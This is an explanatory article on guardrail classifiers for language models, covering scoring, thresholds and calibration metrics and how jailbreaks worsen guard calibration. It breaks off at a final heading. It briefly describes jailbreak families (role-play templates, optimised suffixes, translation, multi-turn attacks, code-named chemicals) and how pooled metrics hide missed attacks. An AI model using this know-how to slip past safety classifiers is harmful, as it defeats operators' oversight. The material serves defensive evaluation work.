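# Calibration and robustness of guardrail classifiers under jailbreak attacks

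## What is a guardrail classifier, and what does a jailbreak do to its input?

A guardrail is a check outside a language model's own training that can block what users send to the model or what the model sends back. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but that training fails on some wordings, so many operators add a guardrail. Often the guardrail is itself a language model, fine-tuned (trained further) to label texts as safe or unsafe. A trained classifier in this role is called a guard model, and the model it protects is the target model. A jailbreak is an input written to make the target model produce content that its safety training should make it refuse. On a guarded system, a jailbreak must get past both the guard model and the target model's own refusals.

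A guard model outputs a label and the probability it assigns to "unsafe". Operators block a text if that probability is above a cut-off and pass it otherwise. They choose the cut-off using texts they already have, but attackers then send different kinds of text.

### One request through a guarded system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a toxic gas. The guard model first scores the user's message, a task known as prompt classification. If the score is too high, the user gets a stock refusal. Otherwise the message reaches the target model, which may still refuse. The target model's response then goes through a second check, known as response classification, and reaches the user only if it passes.

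*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines the prompt check as a judgement on the prompt alone and the response check as a judgement on the prompt and response together. One model can do both. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Llama Guard at Meta from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and it switches between the two checks when the wording of its instructions changes. They kept the tasks separate because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it, so the same topic can look different in a prompt and in a response.

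Real systems vary this layout. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives a verdict on the prompt before generation, then scores the response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the target model writes it. The two stages have separate thresholds. The system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* first screens all traffic with a classifier that runs on the target model's internal activations and uses very little compute. Flagged exchanges go to a stronger stage, which examines prompt and response together. Anthropic started examining them together after attackers got the model to write about dangerous chemicals under innocuous code names, which made the answer look harmless when read without the question.

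A check can also run after the model responds. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and the model returns a safety assessment with a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, not the share of all misuse caught.

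### From two logits to a score

A language-model guard classifies by generating text. For every token in its vocabulary, the network computes a number called a logit, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to always generate "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, followed by a list of violated categories if the token is "unsafe". The score can therefore be computed from the probabilities for that first token, before the guard generates anything else.

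The calculation ignores the rest of the vocabulary. It takes the logits of the two label tokens and rescales them with a softmax, a function that turns a set of numbers into probabilities summing to one. In the notation of Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, the score is

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

where each *z* is a logit. Other guards use other words for the labels, such as "yes" and "no" or "harmful" and "unharmful", and Liu and colleagues apply the same rescaling to all of them. Dividing through by the numerator gives an equivalent form, which *PSRT* (2025) writes out for the "safe" label:

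$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. It is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.953 when the "unsafe" logit is 3 higher, and 0.047 when it is 3 lower, so a moderate change in the gap can move a text from near-certain "unsafe" to near-certain "safe". The rescaling also discards the logits' absolute size. A text unlike anything in the guard's training might give both labels low logits, but the two probabilities must still sum to one, so the score cannot show that the text is unfamiliar.

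Many evaluations use the label the guard generates instead of a score. *DARWIN* (2026) compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for Google's ShieldGemma, but uses the generated label for Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and several others. If the guard always outputs its most likely token, and that token is one of the two labels, this amounts to an implicit cut-off of 0.5. Wang and Li argue that Qwen3Guard does not allow a tunable cut-off because it writes its verdict as a line of structured text. That seems too strong, and they make a competing product. The first token of such a line is uninformative, but an evaluator with access to the logits could compare the labels' probabilities at the position where the label appears.

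### The threshold and its two errors

The threshold is the score at or above which the system blocks a text. Wang and Li's platform offers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as presets. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that the system blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it blocks. A false negative is a harmful text that the system lets through, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts it lets through. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

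In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 1.83%. Eleven of these were among 805 ordinary instructions, and 22 were among 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look toxic. Of the same 1,805 prompts, JBShield rejected one and GradSafe rejected three. *HE-Guardrail* attributes these lower rates to more permissive rules rather than better discrimination; a guardrail that blocked nothing would have a false positive rate of zero. Anthropic reports that its deployed system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during one month of live traffic, but this figure is hard to compare with the 1.83% because the queries were quite different.

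Operators who care about false positives often choose an acceptable false positive rate first, then set the threshold to match. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) does this for detectors that score a prompt from the target model's internal signals. It scores a set of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that a chosen share, say 5% (about ten of 200 prompts), lands above it. The method needs no attacks, which is useful because an operator has plenty of harmless traffic but cannot collect future jailbreaks. However, it fixes the false positive rate only on the sampled prompts, and it does not control the false negative rate, which depends on the attacks.

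A guard is calibrated if its scores can be trusted as probabilities, so that nine in ten texts that score 0.9 are unsafe. A guard can sort texts well without being calibrated.

### Five ways to reword a request

A jailbreak changes the text of a request but keeps its aim. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of guardrails, sorts the attacks into five families.

- Manual role-play templates place the request inside a scenario or persona that a person has written and others copy.
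- Optimised text is the product of a search algorithm, which over hundreds of rounds either adjusts an unreadable string at the end of the prompt (the attack called GCG) or evolves a readable passage around the request (AutoDAN).
- In the third family another language model writes the prompt, rephrasing the request in the light of the target model's replies (PAIR and TAP) or altering templates that people wrote (LLM-Fuzzer).
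- Disguised requests hide the aim inside the wording, for instance by splitting it into innocent-looking parts (DrAttack) or translating it into a language in which safety training is weak (MultiJail).
- Multi-turn conversations spread the request over several messages that begin harmlessly and move towards the goal by steps (ActorAttack and X-Teaming).

The boundaries between these five families are not sharp, and other researchers draw them differently. Tehabsim and colleagues, for example, count twelve families, three of which are persuasive rewrites by three different models. In all five families here, the input differs from the labeled texts on which the guard was trained.

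Llama Guard's training set shows how a classifier's training data can come to differ from the jailbreaks it faces. Inan and colleagues took only the first message of each conversation in a set that Anthropic had gathered for research on harmlessness. An internal Llama model then wrote new responses, some compliant and some refusing, and Meta's red team (staff who probe a system for failures) labelled the results. This produced 13,997 prompts and responses, three quarters of which were used for training. Because the prompts are opening messages typed by people, the set has no later turns and probably very little that resembles the output of a search algorithm.

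A jailbreak can disguise a request only so much, because the target model must still be able to recover it. Some disguises make this harder for the model. Anthropic found that certain jailbreaks cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%, though the drop varied widely by technique.

A jailbreak can change the response less than the prompt, because an attacker who wants usable instructions needs a response that contains them, however strange the prompt is. Guards' probabilities stay more reliable for responses than for prompts, and Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is because jailbreaks move prompts further from familiar text than they move responses. The code-named chemicals are the exception, because the attacker had the response disguised too.

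### Three things that can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a classifier was built on and those it now receives. Three kinds of shift matter for a guard with a fixed threshold, and each damages something different.

When attackers change their wording, the scores of harmful texts change, and so does the false negative rate. The false positive rate does not change, because the harmless texts are the same. An operator who monitors only complaints about wrongly blocked messages would therefore not notice the change in false negatives.

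Harmless traffic can also change without an attacker. Prompts from real users differ from those in curated instruction datasets. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold for 5% false positives on curated instructions, then ran it on harmless prompts from real users. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of them, depending on the target model.

The third change is in the share of attacks among all requests. Here no individual score moves and neither error rate does, as Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, points out for detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in documents that a model reads). What changes is the meaning of a verdict. Take an invented guard that blocks 1% of harmless requests and misses 20% of attacks, and give it 10,000 requests:

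| Attacks among 10,000 requests | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are attacks | Attacks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 90% | 200 |

When attacks are rare, most of the users blocked are innocent. Nearly every block is correct when attacks are common, but ten times as many attacks get through. Any measure that pools harmful and harmless texts will therefore differ between the two rows, even though the guard is the same.

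### Counting successful attacks

Benchmarks report two figures for a guard under attack, and they can lie far apart. The pass rate, which Wang and colleagues call the pass guardrail rate (PGR), is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that pass the guardrail and also draw a harmful answer from the target model:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{attacks passed}}{\text{all attacks}} \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attacks passed and answered harmfully}}{\text{all attacks}}$$

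Suppose a guard passes all 100 jailbreaks it receives, and the target model refuses 95 and answers 5. The PGR is 100% and the ASR is 5%, but the low ASR is due entirely to the model's refusals. If the same guard is placed in front of a more compliant model that answers 60 of the 100, the ASR rises to 60% while the PGR stays at 100%. If the first model instead gets a better guard that blocks 40 attacks, all of them among the 95 the model would have refused anyway, the PGR falls to 60% and the ASR stays at 5%.

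Wang and colleagues' results include something close to the first case. They sent 315 harmful prompts in Bengali to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Llama Guard checking the prompts. The guard passed 95.2% of them, but the ASR was 4.4%, the same as with no guard. The same guard passed everything from the multi-turn attack X-Teaming, which is a similar PGR, but the ASR was 91%, so nearly all of the difference in ASR came from how the target model responded.

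The PGR is therefore the better measure of a guard that checks prompts, and the ASR is the better measure of the whole system. The PGRs of prompt checks and response checks are hard to compare, because Wang and colleagues count a response check as failing only when it misses harmful content in the response, so an attack that the target model refused does not count against the check. For every guard model they ran on responses, the PGR equals the ASR. Averaged over nine attacks, Llama Guard has a PGR of 70.4% as a prompt check and 22.5% as a response check. The ASR is almost the same in both cases, at 22.7% with the prompt check and 22.5% with the response check, compared with 23.7% with no guard.

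The ASR also depends on how answers are graded for harm. In these tests, GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a success, so an answer that gave the attacker part of what they wanted counted as a failed attack.

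## What does it mean for a guard's score to be calibrated?

A calibrated guard's scores match frequencies, so that 3% of the texts it scores at 0.03 are harmful. The formal definition that Liu and colleagues apply to guard models goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). It uses confidence, the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

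$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true class and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. Out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.

Calibrated scores let an operator calculate a threshold from the damage each kind of error does. Suppose a missed attack does 19 units of damage and a wrongly blocked message does 1. If a text has probability *p* of being harmful, the expected damage is 19*p* from passing it and 1 − *p* from blocking it, so blocking is better when *p* is above 0.05. The operator can use 0.05 as the score threshold only if one in twenty texts scored 0.05 is harmful. Setting the threshold from a sample of harmless prompts does not require calibration, because that method uses only the order of the scores.

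The share of attacks in the traffic changes what a score means, just as it changes what a block means. If a guard is calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, a score of 0.9 on that set means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is harmful. If only 1% of an operator's traffic is harmful, and the texts within each class are otherwise the same, the odds for that score fall by a factor of 99 to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) state that the probabilities from their guard model, LLaDA-Guard, are based on the assumption that harmful and harmless texts are equally common.

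### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Confidence is continuous, so a test set rarely contains enough texts with exactly the same confidence to check the definition directly. Researchers instead sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a wide gap may come from only a few texts.

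The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration. Liu and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins.

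Suppose a guard with a threshold of 0.5 receives 100 jailbreaks. It scores 60 at 0.03 and passes them, and scores the other 40 at 0.97 and blocks them. A 0.03 probability of "unsafe" is a 0.97 probability of "safe", so the guard's confidence is 0.97 every time and all 100 predictions fall in one bin. Only the 40 blocks are correct, so accuracy in that bin is 0.40 and the ECE is 0.97 − 0.40 = 0.57.

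Suppose we add 9,900 harmless prompts and the guard scores each at 0.03, so its confidence is still 0.97 on every text. It is now right on 9,940 of 10,000 texts, an accuracy of 0.994, so the ECE falls to 0.024, but the same 60 attacks still pass. On a reliability diagram, the guard would now look slightly underconfident because its accuracy is higher than its confidence.

### Two ways to fill the bins

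Some researchers bin the score for "attack" instead of the confidence in the predicted class. The formula stays the same, but the average score replaces confidence and the share of attacks replaces accuracy. Liu and colleagues bin confidence and Biswas bins the attack score, so their ECEs are not directly comparable. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021), among other works, treats calibration of the positive-class score (here, the score for "attack") as the ordinary meaning of calibration for two classes. It reserves the name "confidence calibration" for calibration of the confidence in the predicted class.

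The choice of convention makes little difference in this example. Under the second convention, the 100 jailbreaks fall into two bins, one at 0.03 and one at 0.97, both containing only attacks. The gaps are 0.97 and 0.03, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.594, compared with 0.57 under the first convention. With the harmless prompts added, both conventions give 0.024.

The two conventions can give very different results, though. For example, a guard might score 50 texts at 0.2 and 50 at 0.8, so that its confidence is always 0.8. Suppose all 50 texts with the high score are harmful, but so are 20 of the 50 with the low score. The guard is right 80 times out of 100, which matches its confidence, so the first convention gives an ECE of zero. The second gives 0.2, because 40% of the texts scored 0.2 are harmful, as are 100% of those scored 0.8. The first convention puts both groups in the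 same bin, where the guard's underconfidence on the high-scoring texts cancels its overconfidence on the low-scoring ones.

*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) makes this objection with a medical example. A patient given a diagnosis with confidence 0.6 wants to know how often that particular diagnosis, rather than diagnoses in general, is correct at that confidence. The paper proposes conditioning on the predicted class as well as the confidence. For a guard with two classes and a cut-off at 0.5, this is equivalent to binning the attack score. The second convention therefore seems better for guards, because operators act quite differently on "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts.

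### Ranking, error rates and probabilities

AUROC is the usual measure of how well a guard separates attacks from harmless texts. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every attack scores higher than every harmless text, and 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance.

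*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that applying a strictly increasing function to the scores does not change the AUROC. Dividing every score by 20, for example, leaves each attack ranked above the same harmless texts as before. A guard that perfectly separated attacks from harmless texts would keep its AUROC of 1, but it would block nothing at a threshold of 0.5 because no score would exceed 0.05.

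Real guards come close to this. Lek and colleagues tested ShieldGemma 2B, the smallest of Google's ShieldGemma guards, on model responses from the SafeRLHF dataset. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking related to the AUROC, was 0.909, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.262. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts flagged), so good ranking with an F1 this low suggests that few harmful responses scored above 0.5. A much lower threshold would probably have raised the F1. Similarly, in Biswas's tests, a language model used as a judge to detect prompt injections had an AUROC of 0.909 on one type but missed 80.5% of them at its fixed threshold.

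A guard can also be calibrated without ranking harmful texts above harmless ones. If 1% of traffic is harmful and a guard scores every text at 0.01, its ECE is zero, its AUROC is 0.5, and it blocks nothing at any useful threshold. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that a classifier can get a perfect calibration result by always outputting the class proportions.

A guard's calibration is separate from its accuracy at a threshold. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single number cut its expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 0.127, but missed the largest share of harmful texts, 54%.

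The Brier score is sensitive to ranking and calibration together. It is the mean squared distance between the score and the truth:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the score of text *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if not. A confident correct score costs almost nothing, a score of 0.5 costs 0.25, and a confident mistake costs nearly 1. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a guard gets the lowest expected cost by giving the true probability. It needs no bins.

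The table compares the guard from the example with two others that differ only in how many of the 100 jailbreaks they miss. Each guard assigns a score of 0.97 to the attacks it catches and 0.03 to both the attacks it misses and all 9,900 harmless prompts. ECE here follows the first convention.

| Attacks missed, of 100 | ECE on the attacks alone | ECE on all 10,000 texts | Brier score on all 10,000 | AUROC on all 10,000 |
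|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.57 | 0.024 | 0.0065 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.020 | 0.0103 | 0.50 |

The ECE on all 10,000 texts improves as the guard gets worse. The guard is slightly too cautious and gives harmless prompts a 3% chance of being harmful, so each missed attack that falls in the same bin brings the bin's actual share of harmful prompts closer to 3%. The Brier score and the AUROC do get worse with every miss, but the Brier score is only 0.0103 even for the guard that misses every attack. An operator who saw that figure without the other rows would have little reason to worry.

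### Severity and the m/N bound

Biswas proposes measuring the attacks separately. Severity is the average probability of "safe" that a guard gives to the attacks it misses. With *M* the set of missed attacks,

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1 - p_i)$$

In the example it is 0.97, with or without the harmless prompts. Attack-only ECE applies the second convention to the attacks alone. Since the true share of attacks in every bin is 1, and no average score can exceed 1, all the gaps point the same way and the bins drop out. What remains is one minus the average score of the attacks:

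$$\text{ECE}_{\text{atk}} = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}(1 - p_i)$$

where $N^+$ is the number of attacks. This is the 0.594 found earlier.

Biswas then proves that a pooled ECE, computed over harmful and harmless texts together, cannot reveal a few confident misses. Suppose that *m* of the *N* inputs are attacks that the guard passes with a score of at most a small ε. These attacks contribute at most *m*/*N* to the pooled ECE, but their severity is at least 1 − ε.

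The severity part is immediate. Each of the *m* attacks has a probability of "safe" of at least 1 − ε, so their average does too. For the ECE part, imagine first that the *m* inputs were harmless, and let $m_b$ be the number of them in bin *b*. Relabelling these as attacks leaves every score as it was and raises the share of attacks in the bin by $m_b/n_b$. The gap between average score and share of attacks can change by no more than that. The bin has weight $n_b/N$, so its contribution to the ECE changes by at most

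$$\frac{n_b}{N} \cdot \frac{m_b}{n_b} = \frac{m_b}{N}$$

and summing over the bins gives *m*/*N*. The proof works for the first convention too, with accuracy in place of the share of attacks. If harmless traffic grows while *m* stays fixed, the bound shrinks towards zero and the severity does not move.

In the example, *m* is 60 and *N* is 10,000, so the bound is 0.006. This equals the difference in pooled ECE between the guard that catches everything (0.030) and the one that misses 60 (0.024). The bound limits the size of the change but not its direction, and here the ECE fell. It also does not limit the error from the other inputs, so a guard that is badly calibrated on harmless prompts will still have a high pooled ECE.

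For example, Biswas reports that Prompt-Guard-2, a small detector from Meta, had a pooled ECE of 0.062 and an attack-only ECE of 0.907 on one injection dataset. The dataset held 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so by the same argument the attacks could have shifted the pooled ECE by at most 60/838, about 0.072, however badly the detector scored them.

Other summaries of the pooled data have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, but the missed attacks share their bin with thousands of harmless texts and barely affect its gap. The calibrated size ratio, from Martin-Maroto and colleagues, adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over all the wrong predictions and divides by *N*. A perfectly calibrated classifier gets 1 on average, and a higher value means overconfidence. If a guard makes 10,000 predictions, each with a stated one-in-a-million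 chance of error, and one is wrong, the ECE is about 0.0001. The ratio is 100, because a calibrated guard would need a dataset 100 times larger to expect one such error. The ratio is therefore more sensitive than ECE to rare, extreme mistakes, but harmless texts still dilute it. For the guard that misses 60 attacks, the ratio is 20 on the jailbreaks alone and 0.2 on all 10,000 texts, which would suggest that the guard is underconfident.

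Severity does not measure how often a guard misses attacks. A guard that misses one attack in a thousand with a score of 0.03 has the same severity as one that misses every attack with that score. Severity also always exceeds 1 − *t*, where *t* is the threshold, because a missed attack scores below *t* by definition. At a threshold of 0.5, severity only has to exceed 0.5, so a value of 0.97 is informative. At 0.004, one of the thresholds in Biswas's tests, severity always exceeds 0.996, so readers can learn little from a value near 1 unless the threshold is reported too. Biswas reports the thresholds and omits severity where there are fewer than ten misses.

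### Test sets with only harmful prompts

Leaving out the harmless texts removes the dilution but creates another problem. Two of the seven prompt sets that Liu and colleagues use contain no harmless prompts at all: SimpleSafetyTests has 100 harmful prompts and HarmBench Prompt has 239. On such a set, accuracy is simply one minus the false negative rate (FNR). If an overconfident guard gives nearly the same confidence *c* to everything, and its accuracy is below *c*, then

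$$\text{ECE} \approx c - (1 - \text{FNR}) = \text{FNR} - (1 - c)$$

With *c* at 0.97, the ECE is the false negative rate minus 0.03. If the share of missed attacks rises from 10% to 60%, the ECE rises from 0.07 to 0.57, even though the guard's confidence has not changed. A paper that reports both a higher false negative rate and a higher ECE on jailbreaks has therefore largely reported the same finding twice. To learn more, it would have to examine the confidence itself, for instance by testing whether the guard's confidence is lower on the attacks it misses than on those it catches.

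A guard that misses more than half of such a set cannot have a low ECE, because its confidence in the more likely of two classes is never below 0.5. If its accuracy is 0.40, its ECE is at least 0.10, even if its confidence is 0.5 on every prompt.

Attack-only ECE is stricter still, because it counts any score below 1 on an attack as an error. Suppose a guard scores 100 texts at 0.7 and 70 of them are attacks. The guard is perfectly calibrated on those texts, yet its attack-only ECE is 0.30. Attack-only ECE therefore measures how low the guard scores attacks. Biswas acknowledges that attack-only ECE, severity and the Brier score on attacks all summarise this one quantity and agree by construction, so they should not count as three pieces of evidence.

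All-harmful test sets also make guards that flag everything look better calibrated than they are. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts. Its ECE was 0.730 on those texts but 0.030 on the harmful ones, which looks almost perfect. OLMo-2-7B had the opposite pattern, with 0.310 on harmful texts and 0.063 on harmless ones. Reporting ECE and the error rate separately for each class shows both failures, which neither a pooled figure nor an all-harmful test set can do.

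## How much worse is calibration on jailbreaks?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how well guard models are calibrated. When six guards judged prompts, their average ECE was 21.1% on ordinary prompts and 50.8% on a set of jailbreaks. This increase reflects both missed attacks and misplaced confidence. When guards judged responses, their ECE was about the same on the jailbreaks as on ordinary text. WildGuard had the lowest ECE of the six, and most of its error seems to have come from too little confidence.

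### Nine guards on ordinary text

The study tests nine open guard models on twelve datasets: seven of prompts, four of responses, and one of jailbreaks used for both tasks. Six guards classify both prompts and responses: the first three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard (Defensive and Permissive), and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The other three classify only responses: MD-Judge from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two classifiers from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and automated attacks. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because their scores are not straightforward probabilities, and ShieldGemma because it checks only one policy at a time.

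Even without jailbreaks, all nine guards had an average ECE above 10%, which Liu and colleagues call poor. The lowest averages were 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge).

ECE also varied widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set, and Aegis-Guard Defensive's ranged from 8.0% to 50.5%. An operator who checked calibration on one public dataset would therefore learn little about calibration on another, even without an attack.

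Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence on prompts from WildGuardMix, a test set that includes adversarial prompts. Liu and colleagues say guard models are generally overconfident, but they note in their appendix that both Aegis guards and MD-Judge are exceptions.

### The same guards on jailbreak prompts

For the jailbreak test, Liu and colleagues took 602 prompts and responses that HarmBench's developers had used to validate a classifier. Attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN had produced the prompts. The table compares each guard's ECE on these jailbreaks with its average ECE over the seven ordinary prompt sets and with its ECE on one of those sets, 239 plain harmful requests from HarmBench.

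| Guard | Seven ordinary sets | Plain HarmBench requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 8.8% | 46.2% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 6.3% | 34.9% |
| Mean of the six | 21.1% | 37.2% | 50.8% |

The paper prints an average of 54.0% for the jailbreaks. That is the mean of the first five guards, without WildGuard.

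Every guard's calibration was worse on jailbreaks than its average on the ordinary sets, by 18 to 41 percentage points. However, five of the seven ordinary sets contain harmless prompts, so the prompts being compared differ in their mix of harmful and harmless requests as well as in their wording. The plain HarmBench requests are a better baseline, but an imperfect one, because they are not the same requests as those in the jailbreak set.

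The ECEs of Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were 29 to 37 points higher on jailbreaks than on plain requests. Llama Guard's ECE barely changed, and the ECEs of the two Aegis guards, which NVIDIA built from Llama Guard, fell. Llama Guard and the Aegis guards were already poorly calibrated on plain requests, possibly because some of those requests ask for copyrighted text, which the guards' policies may not treat as harmful. So the jailbreaks mainly worsened calibration in guards that had been better calibrated than the rest on plain requests. Jailbreak length does not explain the worse calibration, since the three Llama Guards had high ECEs on both short and long jailbreaks.

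### Missed attacks and hesitant catches

The share of harmful prompts in a set affects how much of its ECE reflects missed attacks. Liu and colleagues report false positive and false negative rates for the three Llama Guards on the ordinary sets. The table gives the rates for the original Llama Guard. The fourth column combines both rates with the number of prompts in each class.

| Prompt set | Share harmful | Harmful prompts missed | All prompts misjudged | ECE |
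|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 53.0% | 7.9% | 11.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 28.9% | 14.8% | 9.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 28.6% |
| XSTest | 44% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 20.5% |
| Aegis | 65% | 39.9% | 27.0% | 29.6% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| HarmBench | 100% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 68.1% |

On the five mixed sets, the ECE roughly follows the share of all prompts the guard misjudged, not the share of harmful prompts it missed. The clearest case is ToxicChat, a set of prompts that people typed into a chatbot demo. Llama Guard missed more than half of the harmful prompts there, but its ECE was only 11.0% because seven in eight prompts were harmless and it passed nearly all of those.

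On the ordinary sets, the three Llama Guards usually missed a larger share of the harmful texts than they wrongly flagged of the harmless ones. This was true in 26 of 27 comparisons, which cover each guard on the nine sets (five of prompts and four of responses) that contain both classes. The exception is Llama Guard 3 on HarmBench's responses, where it flagged 35.3% of the harmless ones and missed only 3.7% of the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues infer that the guards are overconfident in the direction of "safe". That is plausible, but error rates do not measure how confident the guards were when they erred.

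There is no such table for the jailbreaks, and the paper does not state how many of the 602 prompts count as harmful. Since HarmBench consists of requests for harmful behaviour, probably all of them do. In that case the ECE limits how high the scores can have been. If a guard gives a harmful prompt the score *p* and passes it, the guard is wrong with confidence 1 − *p*, so the gap between confidence and correctness is 1 − *p*. If the guard blocks the prompt, it is right with confidence *p*, and the gap is again 1 − *p*. Averaging within a bin can cancel gaps but cannot enlarge them, so

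$$\text{ECE} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

The right-hand side is the attack-only ECE from the previous section. Llama Guard's ECE of 69.3% means its average score on the jailbreaks was at most 0.307. It must also have missed at least 39% of them at a threshold of 0.5, because each prompt it caught adds at most 0.5 to the sum.

WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts but an ECE of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues present as a warning that a guard can classify well and still be unreliable. An F1 that high means it misclassified at most 13.4% of the prompts, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless. Even if WildGuard had been 100% confident in every error, those errors would account for only 13.4 points of the ECE. At least 21.5 points must come from the prompts it classified correctly, so its average confidence on those was at most about 75%.

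If the F1 and the ECE come from the same verdicts, WildGuard was mostly underconfident on the jailbreaks. Lek and colleagues cite this study as evidence that guards are overconfident under jailbreaks, but for WildGuard the numbers suggest the opposite. An operator might welcome underconfidence, because lower confidence on strange prompts could serve as a warning. The distribution of WildGuard's confidence on the jailbreaks would help, but the study's plots cover only other sets.

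### Why responses fared better

For responses in the jailbreak set, the nine guards' ECE ranged from 12.1% for Aegis-Guard Permissive to 30.8% for Llama Guard. The average was 20.3%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary responses. This fits Liu and colleagues' conjecture that jailbreaks change prompts more than they change responses.

In their data, the ordinary HarmBench response set and the jailbreak set contain nearly the same responses, 596 in one and 602 in the other. The guards are given each response with the plain request in the ordinary set and with the disguised request in the jailbreak set. The average ECE of the nine guards was 19.8% with the plain requests and 20.3% with the disguised ones, so the disguise made almost no difference on average. But the ECE of HarmBench's Llama-based classifier rose from 15.1% to 27.1%, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 27.2% to 20.8%.

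Part of the gap between prompts and responses comes from how many of each are harmful, rather than from jailbreaks. In the ordinary HarmBench set, all of the plain requests are harmful, but only 45% of the responses are. Llama Guard missed almost the same share of both, 49.8% of the requests and 47.0% of the harmful responses, but its ECE was 68.1% for requests and 23.2% for responses. The harmless responses, most of which it judged correctly, lowered the response ECE. The jailbreak set probably has the same imbalance, so its prompt and response ECEs exaggerate how much more reliable guards are on responses.

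### Responses from different models

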